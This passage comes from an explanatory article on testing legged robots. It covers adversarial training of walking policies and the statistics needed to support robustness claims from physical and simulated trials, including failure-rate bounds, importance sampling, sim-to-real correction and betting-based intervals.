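| Standard stairs | +0.26 | +0.008 |
| Random stones | −0.26 | +0.006 |

The changes are small. The largest increase in tracking error, 0.008 metres per second, is less than 2 per cent of a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second. On rough ground, the robot used less torque and followed commands slightly better.

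### Why constant attacks make a robot over-cautious

Shi and colleagues kept the share of attacks low because an attacker makes robots fall so easily that too many attacks can teach the policy to be over-conservative. A simple model shows how the share matters. Suppose a fraction p of the training runs includes an attack. A more cautious gait, perhaps with shorter steps, gains G points of reward in an attacked run by preventing falls. In an ordinary run it loses L points because the robot follows its commands less closely. Training favours the cautious gait if

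$$p\,G>(1-p)\,L$$

If 5 per cent of training runs include an attack, training favours a change in gait only when the gain in an attacked run is more than 19 times the loss in an ordinary one. If half the runs include an attack, the gain only has to exceed the loss. If every run includes one, training favours any gait that helps against the attacker, however badly the robot walks in ordinary use.

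The incentive for the policy to be cautious is even weaker at first, because attacked runs end early. If attacked runs last 2 seconds and ordinary runs last 20, attacked steps make up only about 0.5 per cent of the training data. That share rises as the policy learns to stay upright.

An attacker can also attack only at critical moments. Zhang and colleagues compared these selective attacks with constant ones in simulation. They trained policies against each kind of attacker at four strengths, then tested them without disturbances. As the strength increased, the policies trained against constant attacks got worse faster than those trained against selective attacks, and they lost more performance than a policy trained with ordinary random disturbances. If the attacker acts on every step, the policy never experiences the undisturbed walking in which a bolder gait works better. With selective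 attacks, it can learn to be careful at the foot of a staircase and walk normally elsewhere, as long as it can distinguish the two situations from its sensor readings.

The selectively trained G1 followed commands better than the one trained with random disturbances, even in simulations without disturbances. Its average speed error was 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.25. Greater robustness therefore did not appear to reduce accuracy by this measure, although the improvement could be partly due to extra training.

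The right amount of disturbance probably varies from robot to robot. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that has no attacker and instead perturbs a humanoid's reference motions while collecting data. Perturbation strengths of 2, 3 and 4 worked about equally well, but a strength of 1 produced too little exploration and 6 was too aggressive. The best strength depended on how strongly the starting policy responded to perturbations. A 5 per cent share of attacks may suit ANYmal but be too much or too little for another robot.

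Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to caution. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which further training spoils the natural gait a policy learned earlier. After each repair, a tester should therefore repeat the old tests as well as the new attack.

### The humanoid on five kinds of terrain

The clearest physical comparison with success rates comes from the humanoid study, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in July 2025. In the version published in March 2026, they compare two policies on a physical Unitree G1, one trained with random disturbances and the other against the selective attacker. The robot walked over five kinds of terrain, with five groups of ten trials on each, and no attacker ran during these trials.

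Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally good policies would differ by at least this much by chance. The table gives this probability for 50 trials per policy on each terrain, which seems to be what the team ran, and for a hypothetical test of 20 trials with about the same success rates. The last column gives the share of the older policy's failures that the new training removed.

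| Terrain | Success, random disturbances | Success, learned attacks | Chance of such a gap through luck, 50 trials | The same, 20 trials | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% | Under 0.1% | 3% | 78% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% | Under 0.1% | 2% | 70% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% | 2% or less | 9% | 76% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% | 4–7% | 41% | 63% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% | 5–12% | 34% | 72% |

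A difference is commonly considered clear if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With 50 trials, the gains on slopes, stairs and gravel meet this threshold, the gain on sand is borderline, and the evidence for a gain on grass is weaker still. With 20 trials, only the gains on slopes and stairs could have met it. If the older policy had succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on grass, even 20 successes out of 20 by the newer policy would not have shown a clear difference.

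Some entries are ranges because half of the ten success rates are odd percentages. Fifty trials scored only as success or failure would give even percentages, since each trial counts for two percentage points. The team may have scored some trials as partial successes, or the description of the trials may be wrong.

With five terrains, there would also be up to a 23 per cent chance of a "clear" difference on at least one of them even if the policies were equally good everywhere. A cautious tester might therefore accept a difference on a terrain only if luck would produce it less than 1 per cent of the time, and only slopes and stairs clearly meet that standard. But success rates rose on all five terrains, and the average rose from 65 to 90 per cent. With 250 trials per policy, luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a million comparisons. The policy trained against attacks was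 almost certainly better overall, even though the results for sand and grass are not conclusive on their own.

The study's headline gain of 40 per cent is relative to the older policy's success rate. The average gain is about 25 percentage points.

The training removed about the same share of failures on all five terrains, which looks more like a general improvement than the repair of one weakness. In simulation, the attacker struck more often on difficult terrain, especially where the robot approached a staircase. If the training had fixed only the weakness found there, it should have removed a larger share of the failures on stairs than on grass. That weakness may have mattered on all five terrains, or the policy may simply have been better trained.

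Under the older policy, the robot often fell at the thin ridges between test surfaces, but under the new one it adapted and stayed stable there. This improvement matches the new policy's training, in which the attacker distorted the terrain heights. A count of the falls at those ridges under each policy would strengthen the evidence for this link.

The group also had the robot perform a two-minute dance. The policy trained with random disturbances drifted from the planned movements and became unstable after 65 seconds, while the policy trained against attacks finished the dance. The paper appears to report one run for each policy.

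### A biped with coupled knees and ankles

The closed-chain study concerns TopA, a two-legged robot that stands 70 centimetres tall and weighs 20 kilograms. Linkages connect its knee and ankle in a loop, called a closed kinematic chain, so turning the knee motor also moves the ankle. Many training systems simplify such a leg to a chain of independent joints.

*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* compares a policy trained with the simplified leg model, one trained with the accurate model, and one trained with the accurate model and learned attacks. Most of its results come from simulation.

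| Test | Where | Simplified leg | Accurate leg | Accurate leg and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before falling under a constant push (10 seconds at most) | Simulation | 4.77 s | 8.48 s | 9.71 s |
| Success with the strongest command noise | Simulation | Not reported | 12% | 73% |
| Indoor course of about 100 metres | Physical robot | Did not finish | About 6 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

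The hardware evidence for adversarial training is a difference in walking time. Both policies with the accurate leg model completed the course, but the one trained with attacks was faster, averaging about 0.54 metres per second compared with 0.28. This counts against the worry that adversarial training makes a policy too cautious. However, the study doesn't mention repeated runs, and the time on a course with narrow corridors also depends on the operator. The policy trained with attacks also walked for 40 minutes in public demonstrations without anyone intervening, but no other policy was tested this way.

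Modelling the leg accurately made the larger difference on hardware, since the robot could not finish without it. It also made the larger difference in simulation, where it added 3.7 seconds to the average time before a fall. The attacks added another 1.2 seconds, although the ten-second limit left little room for further gains.

One simulated result did not carry over to the robot. In a simulated test of forward walking at 0.5 metres per second, the policy with the accurate leg but no adversarial training fell. The physical robot completed the course with that policy, though at a lower average speed. The simulated results are also inconsistent, because the same policy succeeded in all 100 runs at that speed with mild command noise.

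### Extra training as a rival explanation

In these trials, the physical robot improved after engineers trained its policy against a weakness that an attacker had found in simulation. The robot may have had the same weakness, but it could also have improved because its policy trained for longer, or because harder training of any kind helps.

The amount of extra training can be large. TopA's attacked policy had 1,000 updates of ordinary training and another 1,000 against the attacker. With 4,096 robots and 24 steps per update, the second 1,000 updates amount to about 23 days of simulated walking. The study used the same rewards and random disturbances for all its policies, but doesn't report whether the others received the extra updates. The same question applies to the G1 trials, where the adversarial training started from an already trained policy.

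Fine-tuning can help even without an attacker. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* reports that it made walking more robust on slippery and uneven ground. In *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026), the fine-tuning stage adds more varied terrain and more noise, and the resulting policy crosses diverse terrains. Cha's group also got the humanoid TOCABI across a soft mat without training it against an attacker. ANYmal's better balance on the mattress may therefore be partly due to harder training in general.

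An improvement on the physical robot is weaker evidence that the weakness was real if extra training alone would probably have produced it. Suppose repairing a real weakness improves the robot 90 per cent of the time, and extra training alone does so 60 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the weakness was 50 per cent likely to be real should raise that estimate to only 60 per cent after seeing an improvement. If extra training alone helped just 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent.

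Some evidence suggests that harder training is not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used the same limits for the random disturbances and the attacks, so the attacked policy was not trained on a wider range. Their constant attacks were harder than the selective ones but produced worse policies, which suggests that the timing of attacks matters, although they compared the two only in simulation.

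Hardware demonstrations can't show whether a repair helps the physical robot unless they include a comparison policy. *HAFO* (2025) trains a humanoid's legs to cope with an adversarial upper body and gradually increasing forces. Its push tests compare the full method with a version trained without the forces, but its trials on a physical G1 show only the finished policy completing tasks.

A control experiment could separate the explanations. Engineers would make three copies of the same trained policy and give each the same number of further updates, with the same rewards and the same limits on disturbances:

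1. The first copy continues with ordinary random disturbances.
2. The second receives attack sequences recorded from other simulated robots. These are as strong and as smooth as real attacks but arrive at the wrong moments.
3. The third faces the live attacker.

The engineers would repeat the training several times for each copy, because two runs of the same method can produce policies of different quality. They would then test all the policies on the physical robot, both on difficult terrain and under the attack that toppled the original policy. The operator should not know which policy is running.

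If all three kinds of policy improve equally, extra training explains the gain. If the second and third do better than the first, the stronger and longer-lasting disturbances helped, but their timing didn't matter. If only the third improves, the benefit comes from aiming at the policy's weak moments.

Even that last result would not prove that the unrepaired robot had the simulated weakness. Shi's group had direct evidence for ANYmal because they attacked the physical robot before repairing its policy. The corresponding test for the G1 would be to run the older policy on the physical robot and add the attacker's errors to its orientation and terrain-height inputs, starting on a level floor.

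## How many physical trials does a claim of robustness need?

A physical robot that fails in one trial out of eight has about a 7 per cent chance of surviving 20 trials in a row, so 20 survivals are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

If the robot fails with probability q in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 survivals is (1 − q)²⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

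$$(1-q)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/20}=0.139$$

A robot with a failure rate above 13.9 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the trials cannot rule out lower rates with 95 per cent confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same figure, and gives 5.8 per cent for 50 trials without a failure. Even a perfect score on one surface in the G1 terrain trials would therefore not have ruled out a failure rate of 5 per cent.

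The same equation gives the number of trials needed for a chosen bound. If some trials fail, the bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5 per cent. In 20 trials, one failure raises the bound from 14 to 22 per cent.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
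| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Some results are not simply a pass or a fail, such as an error in following commands. If each result is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin around the average. It states that the average of t independent results differs from the true average by γ or more with a probability of at most 2exp(−2tγ²). Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for γ gives

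$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2t}}=\sqrt{\frac{3.69}{40}}=0.30\quad\text{for }t=20$$

A failure rate of 40 per cent measured over 20 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent. This margin of 30 percentage points is wider than the first bound because it covers errors in both directions and allows for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. It shrinks slowly as trials are added. A margin of 15 points takes 82 trials, and one of 5 points takes 738.

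Both calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up, the same operator or continuous operation can make robot trials resemble one another. In the extreme case, if 20 trials were split over four sessions and all the trials in a session gave the same result, the tester would have only four independent results. Four survivals give an upper bound of 53 per cent on the failure rate.

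The length of a trial also matters. If the risk of failure stays constant, a robot that fails in 1 per cent of ten-second trials has only a 3 per cent chance of walking for an hour without failing.

### Ordinary use and worst cases

A tester can ask how often the robot fails in ordinary use, or whether any disturbance within stated limits can make it fail. The answer to the first is an average:

$$q=\sum_x p(x)\,F(x)$$

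Here p(x) is how often the conditions x occur in use, and F(x) is the chance that the robot fails under them. The second concerns only the largest value of F(x), however rare the conditions that produce it are.

An attack's success rate is also an average, but over conditions the attacker chooses. Suppose an attack topples a robot in 90 per cent of trials. Similar disturbances would cause a fall in about 0.001 per cent of walks if they occurred in one walk in 100,000, and in 9 per cent if they occurred in one walk in ten. The success rate alone is therefore not enough to estimate how often the robot will fall in use.

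Importance sampling can connect the two. The tester deliberately tries dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure less weight:

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{s(x_i)}$$

A test that tries hard conditions more often than they occur in ordinary walks can still estimate the ordinary failure rate if each failure is weighted by how often its conditions occur in ordinary walks, divided by how often the test tries them. Suppose strong pushes occur in 1 per cent of ordinary walks but in half of 100 tests, and cause all 30 falls. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.02/100, or 0.6 per cent.

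The calculation needs p(x), which is rarely known for legged robots. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) had to assume a distribution of pushes because no standard specified one. The test must also give every relevant failure some chance of appearing, because an attacker that keeps repeating one successful sequence provides no information about the other failures.

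A single average can also hide where a robot is weak. In one of Weng and colleagues' simulated push tests on legged robots, a robot survived at least 100 trials at each of three speeds: 0.2 metres per second backwards, stepping in place, and 0.4 metres per second forwards. At 0.2 metres per second forwards, it fell in two of five trials. If all four speeds were equally common, the average failure rate would be about 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent at the speed where it fell.

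Showing that an attack works takes far fewer trials than showing that a controller is robust. Suppose a robot falls in all four attacked trials and stays up in all four unattacked ones. If the attack had no effect, the chance that all four falls would occur in the attacked trials is 1 in 70. But if a robot stays up in 20 attacked trials, that shows only that this attacker, used in this way, succeeds in less than about 14 per cent of trials.

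### Assuming a limit on the sim-to-real gap

Thousands of simulated trials are easy to run, so one way to reduce the number of physical trials is to bound the failure rate in simulation and then allow for the difference from hardware. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) first derives bounds for a simulator that exactly reproduces the range of conditions and outcomes on the robot, then extends them to tolerate a stated difference between simulator and robot.

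For example, 1,000 simulated trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the simulated failure rate. If the physical failure rate is at most 5 percentage points higher, its upper bound is 5.3 per cent. About 55 physical trials without a failure would give the same bound without that assumption.

The assumed 5-point gap is hard to justify. In the car trials of Dawson and colleagues, the original policy's failure rate was about 20 percentage points higher on hardware than in simulation. More simulated trials would not have corrected a wrong assumption about that gap. A cautious engineer can assume a larger gap, but that weakens the bound.

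Vincent and colleagues checked their failure bound on a simulated four-legged Ant. They calculated it 1,000 times, each time from a new batch of 100 runs, and it held at least as often as its confidence level required. Because the "true" failure rate also came from simulation, this confirms the statistics but does not test the assumed gap between simulation and hardware.

They also warn against testing several policies and reporting the uncorrected bound for the best one. Suppose engineers test ten repaired policies for 20 trials each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 13.9 per cent. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one policy survives all 20 trials. To keep the overall chance of error at 5 per cent, the engineers can allow each policy a 0.5 per cent chance, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate of a policy with 20 survivals to 23 per cent.

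### Pairing physical and simulated trials

A tester can measure the gap instead of assuming it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They run some trials both on the robot and in a simulation with matching conditions, then run many more in simulation alone. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j}_{\text{extra simulations}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction from pairs}}$$

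where y is a physical score and f is a simulated one. If the robot succeeds in 80 per cent of the extra simulations, but its physical success rate in the pairs is 10 points below the simulated rate, the estimate is 70 per cent. The main version of SureSim uses the simulated halves of the pairs in the first average too.

The correction is precise only if the difference y − f varies less than the physical scores do. If the physical and simulated scores have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ exceeds 0.5. A simulator that overestimates every score by 10 points can therefore still be useful, because a constant error does not add variance. Matching the average physical score is not enough, since the simulator can be useless if it fails in different trials from the robot.

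Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up and placed toy kitchen items. In one experiment, 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations narrowed a 90 per cent confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. The method saved roughly 20 to 25 per cent of the physical trials in the experiments with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, but none when the correlation was about −0.05.

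Pairing may work less well for falls because of the sensitivity to small differences that Dao and Fern describe. SureSim reduces a similar problem for the arm by averaging 20 simulations with starting positions in a 2-centimetre square around the real one. A tester could likewise average simulated walks over small changes in stride timing, but each physical trial would still give a single pass or fail.

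### One round of the betting method

Chen and Weng's 2026 method needs neither an assumed gap nor matching pairs. Before every physical trial, it makes an imaginary bet against each possible failure rate μ. The wealth for each rate starts at 1. Simulations help set the stakes, but only physical results change the wealth.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a failure rate of 50 per cent is plausible. Simulator A predicts a failure rate of 10 per cent, with a variance of 0.09. Simulator B predicts 40 per cent, with a variance of 0.24. A round runs as follows:

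1. The method gives both simulators equal trust, so the combined prediction has a mean m of 0.25 and a variance v of 0.165.
2. It calculates the stake λ against the candidate rate μ = 0.5. At full betting strength, this is

$$\lambda=\frac{m-\mu}{v+(m-\mu)^2}=\frac{-0.25}{0.165+0.0625}=-1.10$$

3. The robot performs the trial. The result y is 0 if it survives and 1 if it fails.
4. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(y − μ). If the robot survives, this factor is 1.55, and if it fails, the factor is 0.45.
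5. The method updates its trust according to how well each simulator predicted the result. With a learning rate of 1, a survival raises the trust in A to 68 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 4 per cent.

If the true failure rate is 50 per cent, the two factors are equally likely and average 1, so the bet gains nothing on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, by a result called Ville's inequality. The method rejects the candidate rate once the wealth reaches 20. In this example, the wealth reaches 25 after six survivals in a row, so the method rejects a failure rate of 50 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from the lowest to the highest candidate not rejected.

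The simulators cannot invalidate this guarantee, because the bet on the true rate is fair at any stake they produce. Poor simulators lead to poor bets, so the wealth grows slowly and the interval stays wide. The guarantee requires independent physical trials under the same distribution of conditions, and the method must set each stake before the result is known. The tester can check the interval after every trial and stop at any time. With an ordinary 95 per cent interval, stopping as soon as the results look good would raise the chance of error above 5 per cent.

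However, the method cannot improve on the simple bound when a robot survives every trial. Each survival multiplies the wealth by at most just under 1/(1 − μ), so 20 survivals can bring it to 20 only if μ is above 13.9 per cent, the same limit as before. Simulations can narrow the interval in other cases, but 20 perfect trials cannot support a claim of 99 per cent reliability without an assumption about the simulator.

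*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) used an earlier version that weighted physical results with simulation-guided bets. It produced a single estimate, and the newer version adds an interval with a guarantee.

### Tests on the G1 and the Go2

Chen and Weng tested the method on a physical Unitree G1 that followed joystick commands. They used motion capture to measure how far its velocity and turning rate were from the commanded values. For the simulator bank, they made three versions of the robot in MuJoCo by varying physical parameters such as joint damping. These three versions worked about as well overall as much larger banks of artificial probability distributions, and narrowed the interval faster in the early trials.

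The Unitree Go2 test used the recorded changes in position and heading from the pendulum impacts. Chen and Weng had no matching simulation, so they used synthetic banks of distributions with various averages and spreads but no model of the robot. This was a legitimate test of the method because the interval is valid even if the bank is unrealistic. But neither the G1 nor the Go2 test estimated how often a legged robot falls.

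The published improvements pool results from the G1, the Go2, a wheeled mobile manipulator and synthetic data, so they are not specific to either of the first two robots. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

| Samples | Average reduction in interval width | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
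| Up to 10 | 10% ± 3% | 1.2 times as many trials |
| Up to 30 | 32% ± 8% | 2.2 times as many trials |
| All sample sizes | 52% ± 16% | 4.3 times as many trials |

The gain is smallest when physical trials are scarcest. With ten trials, it is equivalent to running about two more. This gain is measured against the average of several older methods, so it may be smaller against the best of them. A deliberately biased bank still reduced the interval's width by 23 per cent on average, but the spread was 60 percentage points, so it probably widened the interval in some cases.

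### When one adversarial test is harder than another

Attackers can be ranked by how few trials they need to topple a robot. In a 2022 paper on comparing adversarial safety tests, Weng, Castillo and colleagues argue that such comparisons are fair only under certain conditions.

Weng's group first considers tests that choose from the same disturbances but try them in a different order or with different probabilities. If the tester knows nothing about the robot, and every possible response is equally likely, no order is better on average. For example, if exactly one of four pushes topples a robot, and each is equally likely to be that one, any order takes 2.5 tests on average to find it. The group proves the general case by adapting the "no free lunch" theorem from optimisation.

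The theorem does not make learned attacks pointless, because real robots are not equally likely to respond in every conceivable way. An attacker can do better by using patterns in how a particular robot falls, but this advantage may disappear on another robot. In simulations of the two-legged robot Cassie, pushes from one diagonal direction exposed failures in one controller most quickly, while another direction worked better against a second controller. Stronger pushes were not always harder to withstand. At one speed, Cassie stayed up under a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell under one of 10.

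Tests that use different disturbances, or react to the robot differently, must be compared by another standard. Weng and colleagues call test A more aggressive than test B only if every starting condition that is safe under A is also safe under B, and some others are safe only under B. A robot that passes A from some starting condition should then also pass B from there. A higher failure rate under A does not guarantee this. In the same study's simulated driving tests, a learned test caused failures from the most starting conditions, but a scripted lane change followed by braking caused a collision that the learned test did not.

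AGMR can alter all 34 inputs of the walking policy it targets, while the attack on the physical ANYmal altered only the orientation and the commands. Their success rates alone cannot show which search method is better, because the attack spaces and the policies also differ.

Checking whether one test is more aggressive takes many runs. To show that at most a share ε of runs breaks the claim, with an error probability of β, the tester needs

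$$N\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

consecutive successful runs. Weng's group used β = 0.0001, which requires 88 runs for ε = 0.1 and 917 for ε = 0.01. These numbers are easy to reach in simulation but hard on a robot that may fall.

### Test runs that disagree

Repeating even a fair test can change which of two controllers ranks higher. Capito and colleagues estimated the risk of falling for Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane, with a controller based on a physical model and with one that used reinforcement learning. Each test applied a push of up to 80 newtons that switched on and off at a chosen frequency.

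The group repeated an importance-sampling test 35 times for each controller, stopping each time when the estimate seemed stable enough. Pairing every estimate for one controller with every estimate for the other gives 1,225 comparisons. In 35 of them (2.9 per cent), the learned controller appeared safer, the reverse of the usual ranking. The comparisons are not independent, because each estimate appears in 35 of them. A single unusually low estimate for the learned controller could therefore account for all 35 reversals.

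Capito and colleagues propose fixing the number of tests in advance and rounding each estimate to a shared grid, which usually removes small differences between runs. With 10,939 simulated tests in each run, all 35 repetitions gave the same answer for each controller. However, with the settings they used, the grid steps were about 29 percentage points wide, so two controllers with quite different risks could receive the same score. Two similar controllers could also receive very different scores if their estimates fell on opposite sides of a boundary.

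Reversals are much more likely with the numbers of trials that are practical on hardware. Badithela and colleagues note that most robot studies use about 20 to 40. If one controller fails 10 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and each receives 20 trials, the worse one will record fewer failures about 13 per cent of the time and tie another 12 per cent of the time.

Testing both controllers under the same conditions can reduce the number of trials needed. For such matched trials, *Physical AI* recommends McNemar's test, which considers only the conditions where one controller fails and the other survives. If there are six such conditions and the controllers are equally robust, the probability that the same controller survives all six is about 3 per cent. Matching works best when the same conditions tend to be difficult for both controllers. On a walking robot, the tester would therefore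 have to match the timing of each disturbance within the stride as well as its strength.
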